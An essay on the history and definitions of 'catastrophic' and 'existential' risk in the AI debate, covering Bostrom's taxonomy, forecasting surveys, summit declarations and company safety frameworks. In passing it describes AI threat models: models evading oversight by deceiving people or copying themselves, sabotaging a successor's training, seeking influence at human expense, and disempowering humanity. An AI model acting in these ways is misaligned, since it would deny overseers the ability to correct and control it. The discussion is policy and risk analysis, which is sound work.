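# "Catastrophic risk" in the AI debate: its history and how it differs from existential risk

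## How scholars defined catastrophic and existential risk

"Catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" refer to dangers on the largest scale, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Since 2002, scholars have used "existential risk" to mean roughly a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. "Catastrophic risk" has never had a settled definition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković wrote in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book they edited in 2008, that a disaster with 10,000 deaths would be too small to qualify. Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time), a catastrophic risk can involve death or serious injury to just over 50 people.

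Part of the gap arises because the Californian definition omits the word "global". But writers on AI often omit it too, even when they mean a global catastrophe. Readers of a paper or policy therefore can't tell from the term "catastrophic risk" alone whether it refers to a bad industrial accident or the death of a billion people.

### Existential risk and its four classes

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by their scope (personal, local or global) and by how badly they would hurt each person affected (endurable or terminal). Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom defined them as risks that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". They differ from other global risks in that humanity could not recover. Bostrom classed a conventional world war and a decade-long Nazi-style empire as endurable,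 though horrible, and did not count a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as existential either. So from the start, a disaster could kill tens of millions of people without being existential.

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) uses a finer grid, which extends scope beyond "global" to "trans-generational" (many generations) and "pan-generational" (all or almost all future generations). Severity ranges from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic drop in quality of life. The paper sets no death toll for any of these levels. A car theft, for example, is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and crushing. Global catastrophic risks are those that are at least global in scope and at least endurable in severity, which includes the thinning of the ozone layer and a short-lived world tyranny. Existential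 risks are those that are both pan-generational and crushing.

Bostrom then divided existential risk into four classes:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity, meaning a level of productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets that far, because civilisation collapses for good, collapses again and again, or levels off.
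- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of the available value and that nobody can put right. Machines without consciousness might, for example, replace biological minds.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later developments destroy them permanently.

Bostrom observed that most earlier discussion had dealt only with extinction. He conceded that the last two classes in the wider concept are partly matters of ethics, because calling a future "flawed" requires a view of what a good future would contain.

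Even extinction is hard to define. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, found two problems with defining it as the end of the human species. Humanity will die out eventually, at the latest with the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe has to be *premature* extinction. The human species would also end if our descendants evolved into a different one, which need not be bad. Bostrom had dealt with this difficulty by using "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life in general. His usage differs from that in the public debate about AI, where extinction means that every human dies. Under Bostrom's definition, if intelligent machines replaced every person, that would not strictly be extinction, though it might well be a flawed realisation.

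### Parfit's comparison

A disaster that humanity recovers from could still kill billions. The usual argument for drawing the line at recovery anyway goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes at length. In 1984 Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He supposed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the war with survivors, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater.

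This ranking takes into account the future that would be lost as well as the number of deaths. With eight billion people alive, the 99 per cent war would kill about 7.9 billion, and killing the survivors too would add another 80 million deaths. But the survivors could rebuild. Civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so their deaths would also remove nearly all of the history that might have followed.

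Bostrom estimated the value of reducing existential risk. If Earth could sustain a billion people for a billion years, and each lived about a century, there would be about 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Reducing the chance of losing that future by a millionth of one percentage point (10<sup>−8</sup>) would then save an expected 100 million lives. From this Bostrom drew a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe.

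Bostrom listed the strong premises this arithmetic needs: lives usually have positive value, their values add up, and a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person exists yet. Many philosophers reject at least one of these. Greaves points out that it is far from clear how bad extinction is on a "person-affecting" view, which holds, roughly, that outcomes matter for how they affect particular people, not for how many happy lives they contain. People who weigh suffering much more heavily than happiness, or who think humans do terrible harm to other animals, may doubt that extinction is bad at all.

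Someone who sets future generations aside still has several reasons to think extinction would be bad. It would kill everybody now alive. It would also end what the philosopher Robert Adams described as a shared human project, to which we owe some loyalty, and we would fail in whatever duty we have to pass on what our ancestors left us. Greaves adds that people unmoved by extinction will probably still want a term for outcomes like a permanent totalitarian regime, under which vast numbers of people live badly. They would just rank the outcomes in that category differently.

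Another objection accepts that future lives count but disputes how much value reducing extinction risk would add. The model in *Summary: High risk, low reward* discounts each century by the chance that extinction has already happened. In its simplest form, every century carries the same extinction risk *r* and is worth *v* if humanity survives it, so the future has an expected value of *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Removing this century's risk entirely raises that to *v*/*r*. The gain is *v*, the value of one century, whatever the level of risk. This result depends on later centuries staying as dangerous as this one. If the risk fell away after a perilous period, surviving that period would be worth far more. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) objects to maxipok for a different reason, that people can change the long-term future in many ways besides preventing existential catastrophe.

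These disagreements affect where money goes. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, distinguishes between choosing efforts against global catastrophes to minimise expected deaths and choosing them to protect humanity's long-term potential. Suppose one project cuts the chance of Parfit's war that kills 99 per cent of people by a percentage point, and another does the same for the war that kills everyone. The first project would reduce expected deaths by 79 million and the second by 80 million, so they are almost equal on that measure, but the aim of protecting long-term potential strongly favours the second project.

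### Where a global catastrophe begins

In 2008, Bostrom and Ćirković used "global catastrophic risk" loosely, for a risk that might do serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. They would count a disaster that caused 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of losses, such as an influenza pandemic, even if some region escaped, but not one that caused 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake. They left the range between these figures vague and saw no need for a cut-off.

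The 2008 book gave 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses as a clear example of a global catastrophe. Seth Baum's review treated these figures as a minimum, giving the book's definition as roughly that many deaths or that much money "or more". Other scholars proposed much higher thresholds. In 1999, Atkinson proposed the death of a quarter of humanity, and in 2016, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed a tenth. The 10 per cent threshold has since become common, particularly in forecasting. It is now equivalent to more than 800 million deaths, about eighty times the figure in the 2008 book.

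Recent work on AI has not converged on a definition of catastrophic risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10 per cent of the world's population and humanity could eventually recover. Because this counts people affected rather than killed, mass unemployment can qualify, and so can one of the paper's historical examples, the influenza of 1918, which killed 50 to 100 million people, well under a tenth of those alive. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) requires only several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets a still lower threshold of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a collapse of democratic norms. Its experts judged that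 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing such an outcome by 2030 if current practice continued. Without the definition, readers could mistake that finding for a forecast of something close to the end of the world.

### Whether existential risks are a subset

Chin states that existential risk is a subset of catastrophic risk, and Bostrom's 2013 diagram nests the two in the same way. Grey and Segerie treat them as separate categories, distinguished by whether humanity can recover. The choice hardly matters for sudden disasters, since any disaster that kills everyone also meets a threshold of killing a tenth of the population.

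Plateauing is a form of permanent stagnation in which progress flattens out, perhaps somewhat above today's level. Nobody need die early, and people may be no worse off than they are now, but humanity never becomes what it could have been. Bostrom still counts this loss as crushing, though it would not meet a threshold set in deaths or dollars. The claim that existential risks are a subset of catastrophic risks therefore seems right if "catastrophic" refers to value forgone and wrong if it refers to harm done, as it does in most numerical definitions.

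Plateauing is a rather remote worry, and Bostrom thought it looked less imminent in an age of rapid change. AI offers a more pressing case. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction and irreversible collapse from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over the course of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it. People might stay alive and even prosper. This could happen without an acute disaster, if institutions handed over decisions a few at a time. They add that delegation alone does not prove disempowerment, because people may keep the power to take the decisions back.

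Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, draws a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risk. On the decisive hypothesis, an extremely capable AI system causes an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. This is the conventional view, and the philosopher Toby Ord defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up, such as disinformation that erodes trust, cyberattacks that expose weak infrastructure, and automation that unsettles labour markets. Each leaves society slightly less able to absorb the next, until a modest shock triggers an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh does not estimate how likely this is. If the mechanism is real, however, anyone who screens incidents individually for a high death toll will miss every step towards an existential catastrophe.

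One practical reason people still count deaths is that nobody can observe permanence. Greaves gives the example of a totalitarian takeover aided by AI, where nobody could know for certain shortly afterwards whether it would last. When researchers later defined "unrecoverable collapse" for a group of forecasters, they specified a world economy below $1 trillion a year, or a population below one million, for at least a million years.

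### Forecasts at different thresholds

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how much forecasts change with the tier of risk. Bridget Williams reports that the Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions). Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and refined their forecasts over four stages. Since nobody can yet check a prediction about 2100, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring" for long-range answers, which rewarded forecasters for accurately predicting what the other participants would forecast.

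Rose Hadshar sets out the questions on AI. A catastrophe meant that AI caused the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. Extinction meant that AI wiped out humanity or cut its numbers below 5,000. The median answers were these:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
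| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was four times as likely as human extinction from AI, and the superforecasters thought it was between five and six times as likely. Which danger ranks higher also depends on whether the measure is catastrophe or extinction. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4 per cent, almost twice their figure for an AI catastrophe, yet they rated extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. Some of the sceptics' arguments apply mainly to extinction. For instance, they argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to kill them.

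The absolute figures deserve caution because only about 30 AI experts answered these questions, and all the forecasts date from before the release of ChatGPT. Few participants changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results (2023). Discussion below the announcement pointed to a parallel survey in which asking the public for odds instead of percentages lowered extinction estimates by six orders of magnitude. Later results have not settled who was right. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. The gap between the tiers is more reliable than either number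 because it appears within each group.

Other forecasters have used a different threshold between catastrophe and extinction. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a summary of predictions on the platform Metaculus in September 2023, gives a 6.16 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, again defined as the death of a tenth of humanity. It gives a 3.39 per cent chance of "(near) extinction", which requires a 95 per cent fall in population within 25 years. Parfit's war with survivors would therefore count as near extinction on Metaculus but only as a catastrophe in the tournament.

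The newest survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), polled AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026. It reported no estimate for extinction but asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. That death toll is close to the threshold in California's definition. The median expert gave such an event a 62 per cent chance by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70 per cent. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, the experts' median was 1 per cent if AI progress is slow and 5 per cent if it is rapid.

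## From the 2023 extinction statement to the summit declarations

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement called for making it a global priority to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI", "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The Center explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it hoped a short statement would open up discussion.

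The phrase "other societal-scale risks" makes extinction from AI one such risk among several. The Center for AI Safety left "societal-scale" undefined, and the statement's other two examples, pandemics and nuclear war, need not be existential, since humanity has recovered from every past pandemic and could recover from many possible nuclear wars. Signing the statement didn't commit anyone to a probability of extinction. The headline of the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further, putting the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". This compares the size of the two dangers, while the signatories had compared only the priority they deserve.

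### Extreme, societal-scale and catastrophic risks

Researchers used several other terms for large harms from AI that year. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) proposed tests for dangerous capabilities that developers could run before training or releasing a model. It called a risk "extreme" if it could, for example, cause tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or badly disrupt the social and political order. Its examples of disruption range from a war between states to "a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse". Extinction would qualify, though the main text never mentions it, and so would many disasters with far fewer deaths than the 10 million that Bostrom and Ćirković had in mind in 2008.

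The writers chose "extreme" because they needed a threshold that developers could use. Testers can check whether a model helps people build a weapon, but not whether humanity would recover from the attack. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it acted against its developers' intentions. The choice of word does not show that they doubted the risk of extinction. Bengio, who was one of them, signed the extinction statement in the same month.

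In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) chose the broadest term, "societal-scale harms", meaning harms to an entire society rather than to individuals, though harm to individuals also counts if it is widespread enough. In one of their stories, a company accidentally leaks a collection of machine-written hate speech, and people reuse the insults. In another, fully automated companies trade mainly with one another and gradually stop serving human needs. They deplete farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and in the worst case humanity dies before it can shut them down. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticises *TASRA*'s classification for not explicitly considering "omnicide", the death of all humans. None of *TASRA*'s six categories is about extinction, because Critch and Russell sorted harms by who is accountable for them. But they mention extinction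 risk in their introduction, and the story of the automated companies can end in extinction.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside used "catastrophic" as an umbrella term that included existential risks. All three worked at the Center for AI Safety, which had issued the extinction statement. They described catastrophic events as having "devastating consequences for vast numbers of people", without giving a number, and existential risks as catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or a permanent dystopia.

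### The Bletchley Declaration

Governments negotiated their own wording for the AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, quoted from a draft dated 16 October. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union then agreed the final text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Several phrases had changed:

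| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Gravest harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Its source | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Loss of control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
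| What frontier developers build | "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |

The change in the third row matters more than the change from "significant" to "serious", which is minor. The negotiators removed the reference to an AI system that seeks influence at people's expense, which is the starting point of many accounts of how AI could end humanity. "Issues of control" could refer to such a system, but it could also refer to a chatbot that ignores its instructions. The negotiators also removed the word "dangerous" throughout. The final text contains neither "extinction" nor "existential", and it doesn't define "catastrophic".

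Negotiators toned down the draft's account of how a catastrophe might come about, but the published passages don't support the inference that they replaced "extinction" with "catastrophic". Those passages already used "catastrophic", and none of them mentions extinction.

British ministers presented the result as a warning about serious danger. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) quoted the "catastrophic" passage and still used the phrase "potentially dangerous", which negotiators had removed. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said the agreement would help ensure "the long-term future of our children and grandchildren". The French presidency spoke more neutrally of risks that certain frontier models could cause.

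In *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer*, Meyer (2023) found few firm commitments in the declaration and called it a good snapshot of what governments then understood. He noted that it also covered bias, privacy and other immediate concerns, which he contrasted with "more arcane fears" about a rogue AI. Civil society groups complained that the organisers had shut them out. Others wanted stronger action on the largest risks. Meyer cites a *Financial Times* report that several Chinese academics at the summit had signed a separate statement demanding stricter measures against AI's "existential risk to humanity". That phrase does not appear in the declaration, which China's government had just endorsed.

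### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The next summit took place in Seoul in May 2024. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the texts issued there. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union referred only to a "broad range of risks". The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU wrote repeatedly of "severe risks", without using the word "catastrophic", and gave two examples. A model might meaningfully help non-state groups to make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might have the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

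The ministers in Seoul used the milder-sounding "severe" rather than "catastrophic", but they described loss of control more fully than the Bletchley signatories had. They planned to identify thresholds at which a model would pose severe risks without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. China had endorsed the Bletchley text but did not join the Seoul ministerial statement.

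The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the joint text from Paris, does not mention the thresholds. Its signatories praised the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was "the risks of AI to information integrity", which roughly means false and misleading content. Most of the text concerns access to AI, jobs, energy and development. China signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

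In New Delhi in February 2026, 87 countries and two international organisations endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026). This time the list included the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia. The declaration does not contain the words "risk", "harm" or "safety". Governments had called it "especially urgent" at Bletchley to deepen their understanding of AI's potential risks, but in New Delhi they wrote that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important".

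No summit text mentioned extinction, so the texts don't show a milder term replacing it. Governments used "catastrophic" once, at the first summit, and then dropped it. As the organisers widened the agenda from safety to investment, access and development, large-scale harm of any kind took up less of each text.

### The argument over wording

A milder or more concrete term has a political advantage. A legislator who thinks extinction from AI is absurd may still want developers to check whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. If campaigners ask for that check in the name of preventing extinction, they first have to win the much harder argument that AI could cause extinction. Critch and Russell add a reason to use a broader term, since they regard misinformation, election interference and injustice as factors that weaken humanity's ability to survive as a healthy civilisation.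 A term that covers only the final disaster could draw attention away from these causes.

A broad term, however, hides how much is at stake. A leaked file of insults and the end of humanity can both be societal-scale harms. The difference matters because the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it, a principle Price (2024) offers in *Big bang, low bar*. Price suggests the safety record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from AI that threatens the species.

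With eight billion people alive, a one-in-10-million chance of extinction means 800 expected deaths, even without counting future generations. A disaster that kills 10,000 people would have to be 8 per cent likely to have the same expected toll. Someone who hears only that a risk is "extreme" can't tell which of these probabilities should cause concern.

Critics object that this reasoning would let anyone block a technology by imagining a terrible enough outcome. Price accepts that this is a problem when the probabilities are tiny, but replies that the estimates for AI are far from tiny. He grants that these estimates rest on expert judgement rather than large statistical trials, but considers this normal for new technologies and argues that refusing to act is also a choice made under the same uncertainty.

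Those who favour concrete language have some survey evidence. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings about extinction do not mobilise the public because people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The film *The Day After* (1983) did move opinion on nuclear weapons by showing the aftermath of a nuclear war. The paper's explanation is that many viewers at the time remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

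The researchers surveyed 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025 to learn which messages would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

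Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues describe existential risk in their abstract as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

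This method measures relative appeal, so a message can come last and still persuade many people, and respondents who call a message compelling may still not contact a politician. More importantly, the survey compared extinction with other subjects, such as unemployment and harm to children, rather than comparing "catastrophic risk" with "extinction risk" as names for the same danger. The result gives campaigners a reason to talk about jobs, but little guidance on which term to use for the largest risks. The middling score for weapons of mass destruction does suggest that a concrete threat to many lives may do better than an abstract one.

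### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Other critics think that talk of existential risk does harm. Price quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called such narratives "fearmongering" and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand, which draws attention away from the real issues. The editorial added that the image of an all-powerful machine benefits technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating what they do now. Price answers that regulators have to deal with both kinds of risk anyway, and that decisions made today will limit the options available later.

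Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the charge. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, mostly in the United States and some in the United Kingdom. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential threats from AI. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was, and how much it would matter.

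The existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which every group rated as more likely than existential ones. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, by 0.18 points.

In the second experiment, the existential headlines did seem to distract from immediate harms, lowering their perceived impact by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.051), and the larger third experiment showed no such effect.

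This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make readers stop caring about bias or job losses. But the critics also worry about institutions, where attention and money are scarcer. A reader can rate two risks highly at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends time on extinction has less time for discrimination in hiring. Hoes and Gilardi did not study committees, research budgets or newsrooms, so their results don't show whether extinction warnings draw attention and money away from other harms there.

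### Extinction talk in 2026

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He accused the companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" (Fortune, 2026). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but could not leave the race.

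Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. Samuel Marks, another research lead at the company, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and added that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

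Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and it is very high compared with earlier surveys. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave extinction from AI a 1.1 per cent chance by 2050. Hubinger's estimate also refers to future systems, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Hubinger considered current models low-risk.

If Coxon is right about private conversations, some people use milder language in public out of tact, not because their estimates are lower. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a statement in 2023 that used the word "extinction", so there has been no consistent policy of concealment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that people had made Coxon's argument before and asked why this version had spread so much further. Extinction talk had never stopped, but it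 now had a much larger audience. Reporters still chose different words for the same event. Axios put the death of all humans in its headline, while Huamani (2026) wrote of concerns about AI's "potential to elude human control".

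## How AI companies define catastrophic risk

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards it should have in place before training or releasing such a model. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, using an idea from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. At the Seoul summit the following year, more companies promised to write one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have done so, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

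AI companies usually state the size of the harm they want to prevent in a sentence or a footnote, and write far more about the AI abilities that could cause it. These definitions have changed a lot since 2023, and Anthropic and OpenAI now each use two.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2023) defined catastrophic risk as a risk of "large-scale devastation", such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition covered only devastation that an AI model caused directly and that would not have happened without the model. Anthropic noted that the worst catastrophes could be much larger, so the definition included extinction, though it did not name it.

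Anthropic's policy covered only catastrophes that AI causes directly. The company wrote that broader social processes in which AI plays an indirect role were important but outside the policy's scope. This limit would also have excluded most of what Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk, in which small disruptions wear a society down until it collapses, even if the collapse was permanent.

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the US government's rules for handling dangerous germs. In 2023 it placed its own models at level 2, where a model might give information about biological weapons that a search engine couldn't, but too unreliably to be useful in practice. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. Anthropic promised to pause if its models' capabilities grew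 faster than it could put the matching safeguards in place.

This structure changed little in the next three versions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) both open with a commitment about models "capable of causing catastrophic harm". In Anthropic's public log of revisions (Anthropic, 2026), the entries for these versions concern abilities and safeguards, such as a new threshold for models that could help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, and include no new definition of catastrophe.

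Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, catastrophic risk means the gravest harm that advanced AI might do, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The definition no longer includes figures or the condition about direct causes. Anthropic says it uses the term "in its plain meaning" and handles the definitions in laws such as California's SB 53 separately. The term has no settled plain meaning, so readers have little to go on beyond the two examples.

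An attack that killed 5,000 people clearly counted as a catastrophe under version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but under version 3.4 it probably counts only if it also disrupted global systems. Anthropic has thus moved its definition closer to existential risk, which is evidence against the idea that companies use "catastrophic" to avoid talking about extinction.

Anthropic's list of dangerous abilities still includes more specific standards. For help with novel chemical or biological weapons, the company is concerned with events at least as bad as COVID-19, which the World Health Organization estimates led to about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. For AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, the concern is sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. Such sabotage might kill nobody at the time, for instance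 if a model tampered with the training of its successor.

The definition's role has also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, early versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now argues that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It has separated what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to delay in some circumstances. For example, if it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would wait until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was under control, or until it no longer had a significant lead. How much that promise covers depends heavily on what "catastrophic" means.

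### OpenAI's change to "severe harm"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined catastrophic risk as any risk that could "lead to the severe harm or death of many individuals" or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It added that catastrophic risk "includes, but is not limited to, existential risk". OpenAI did not say how many people counted as "many".

OpenAI defined catastrophic risk in an easily missed footnote, and said outright that its framework covered existential risk. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a commentary from DeepLearning.AI, called existential risk "likely mythical" and said OpenAI's risk categories stopped short of considering it. The categories were cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. None of them named extinction, but OpenAI tracked autonomy partly because a model able to do AI research by itself might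 set off runaway self-improvement.

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the term "catastrophic risk" with "severe harm" in the framework it uses to measure and guard against such harm. It defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The new definition doesn't mention existential risk.

OpenAI's 2025 definition is the clearest case among the company policies of a milder term replacing a stronger one. The definition still covers extinction, because it starts at thousands of deaths and has no upper limit. OpenAI also replaced the vague "many" with a number. But it dropped the explicit statement that its worries extended to the end of humanity, and someone who reads only the 2025 definition might not guess that they ever had.

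In May 2026, OpenAI added a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It also covers "severe harm", but its examples start much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The link between the model and the harm can also be weaker than in Anthropic's original policy, because the model only has to "materially contribute". OpenAI calls these dangers "systemic" risks, a term it uses for both catastrophic risk under Californian law and systemic risk under the EU's AI Act.

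### Two definitions in one company

OpenAI uses the Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal obligations in California and the EU, including the reports it must publish on new models. The framework applies to models above the computing thresholds in those laws, mostly once OpenAI has released them. The Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own view of the most serious risks and can go further than the law. OpenAI warns that it "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk".

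Similarly, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, to meet that law and other regulations. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, and the company revised it four times between April and July 2026. A company can change its own definition of catastrophe at any time by revising a voluntary policy like this one, but it can't change the definition in California law.

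A reader can easily misread one document by applying another's definition. If Anthropic reports under its voluntary policy that a model's catastrophic risk is low, a reader who knows the Californian definition might conclude that the model is unlikely to help kill 60 people, but Anthropic's claim covers only far larger disasters. Conversely, a reader who sees "catastrophic risk" in a compliance document might wrongly conclude that the company fears for civilisation. OpenAI's documents are even easier to confuse because both of its frameworks use the term "severe harm". A cyberattack that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would be severe under the Frontier Governance Framework but would fall far short under the Preparedness Framework.

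Anthropic uses the lower figures when it proposes laws. In its Advanced AI Framework, a set of legislative proposals, Anthropic (2026) recommended defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53. The company followed this with a draft federal bill in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, or of more than $1 billion in damage.

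Fifty casualties is a low threshold, but the rule may not be strict, because the government would also have to show that the danger was imminent. That could be very hard to do for a model that nobody has used yet. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that AI safety advocates complained the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic said it would revise the text.

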